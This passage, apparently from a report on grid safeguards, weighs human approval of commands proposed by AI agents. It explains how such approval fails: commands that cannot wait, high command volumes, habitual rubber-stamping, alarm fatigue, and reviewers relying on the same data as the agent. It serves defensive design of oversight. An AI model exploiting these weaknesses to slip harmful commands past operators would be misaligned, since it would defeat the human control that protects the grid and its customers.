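Official documents mention human approval more than any other safeguard. Mondaq advises power generators to require it for safety-critical decisions, and the joint guidance gives several reasons. Operators can supply context, notice errors and stay in practice for an emergency. They may know, for example, that a crew is working near a line that the network model shows as available. They can also question an agent's reason for proposing to disconnect customers, which a gate like Rafy's cannot judge. Approval also makes clear who is responsible.

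One objection is that some commands cannot wait for human review. In the Singapore simulations, the most urgent load-shedding orders could wait only about 0.9 seconds, which is too short for anyone to read them. Grid operators have long allowed some functions to run without a person approving each action. Relays open breakers automatically, and automatic generation control adjusts power stations every few seconds. The people in charge approve the settings beforehand and review the results.

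The number of commands is a problem even when there is time to review each one. The simulated day in the Illinois study contained about 900 breaker commands. Reviewing them at one minute each would take 15 hours, and a minute is a short time to judge how power will redistribute across a network.

Habitual approval is harder to fix because the record still shows that a person agreed. The joint guidance warns about overreliance, and the AI Act requires designers of high-risk systems to make supervisors aware of the tendency to trust automated output. Alrich, who thinks anyone blindly following an AI points to a bigger problem in the industry, underestimates how reasonable the habit is. If 999 of 1,000 proposals are sound, an operator who approves everything is right 99.9% of the time and has little reason from experience to look harder.

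A warning from a consequence check helps only if the operator takes it seriously. The agencies advise owners to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real problems. Suppose 10 of 10,000 commands are harmful, and a check flags 9 of them along with 1% of the harmless ones. The operator would see about 109 warnings, only 9 of them real. Many people who had overridden a dozen false warnings in a row would override the next one too.

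A human approver may also fail to provide an independent check if they rely on the same data as the machine. The BC Hydro operator who closed the breaker by hand relied on the same reversed signal as the automatic equipment. An approval screen that shows only the agent's data and explanation can lead to the same mistake, so it should also show measurements from another source where they exist.

Requiring a person to approve every command is therefore a poor general rule. Individual approval makes most sense for commands that can wait and are hard to reverse, such as opening a major line that cannot soon return to service. For small, frequent setpoint changes, people can approve the limits and let software enforce them. For emergency load shedding, they can approve the plan in advance, including which customers lose power first. A control room could also test whether its operators catch harmful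 commands by mixing some into simulator exercises and counting how many they reject.
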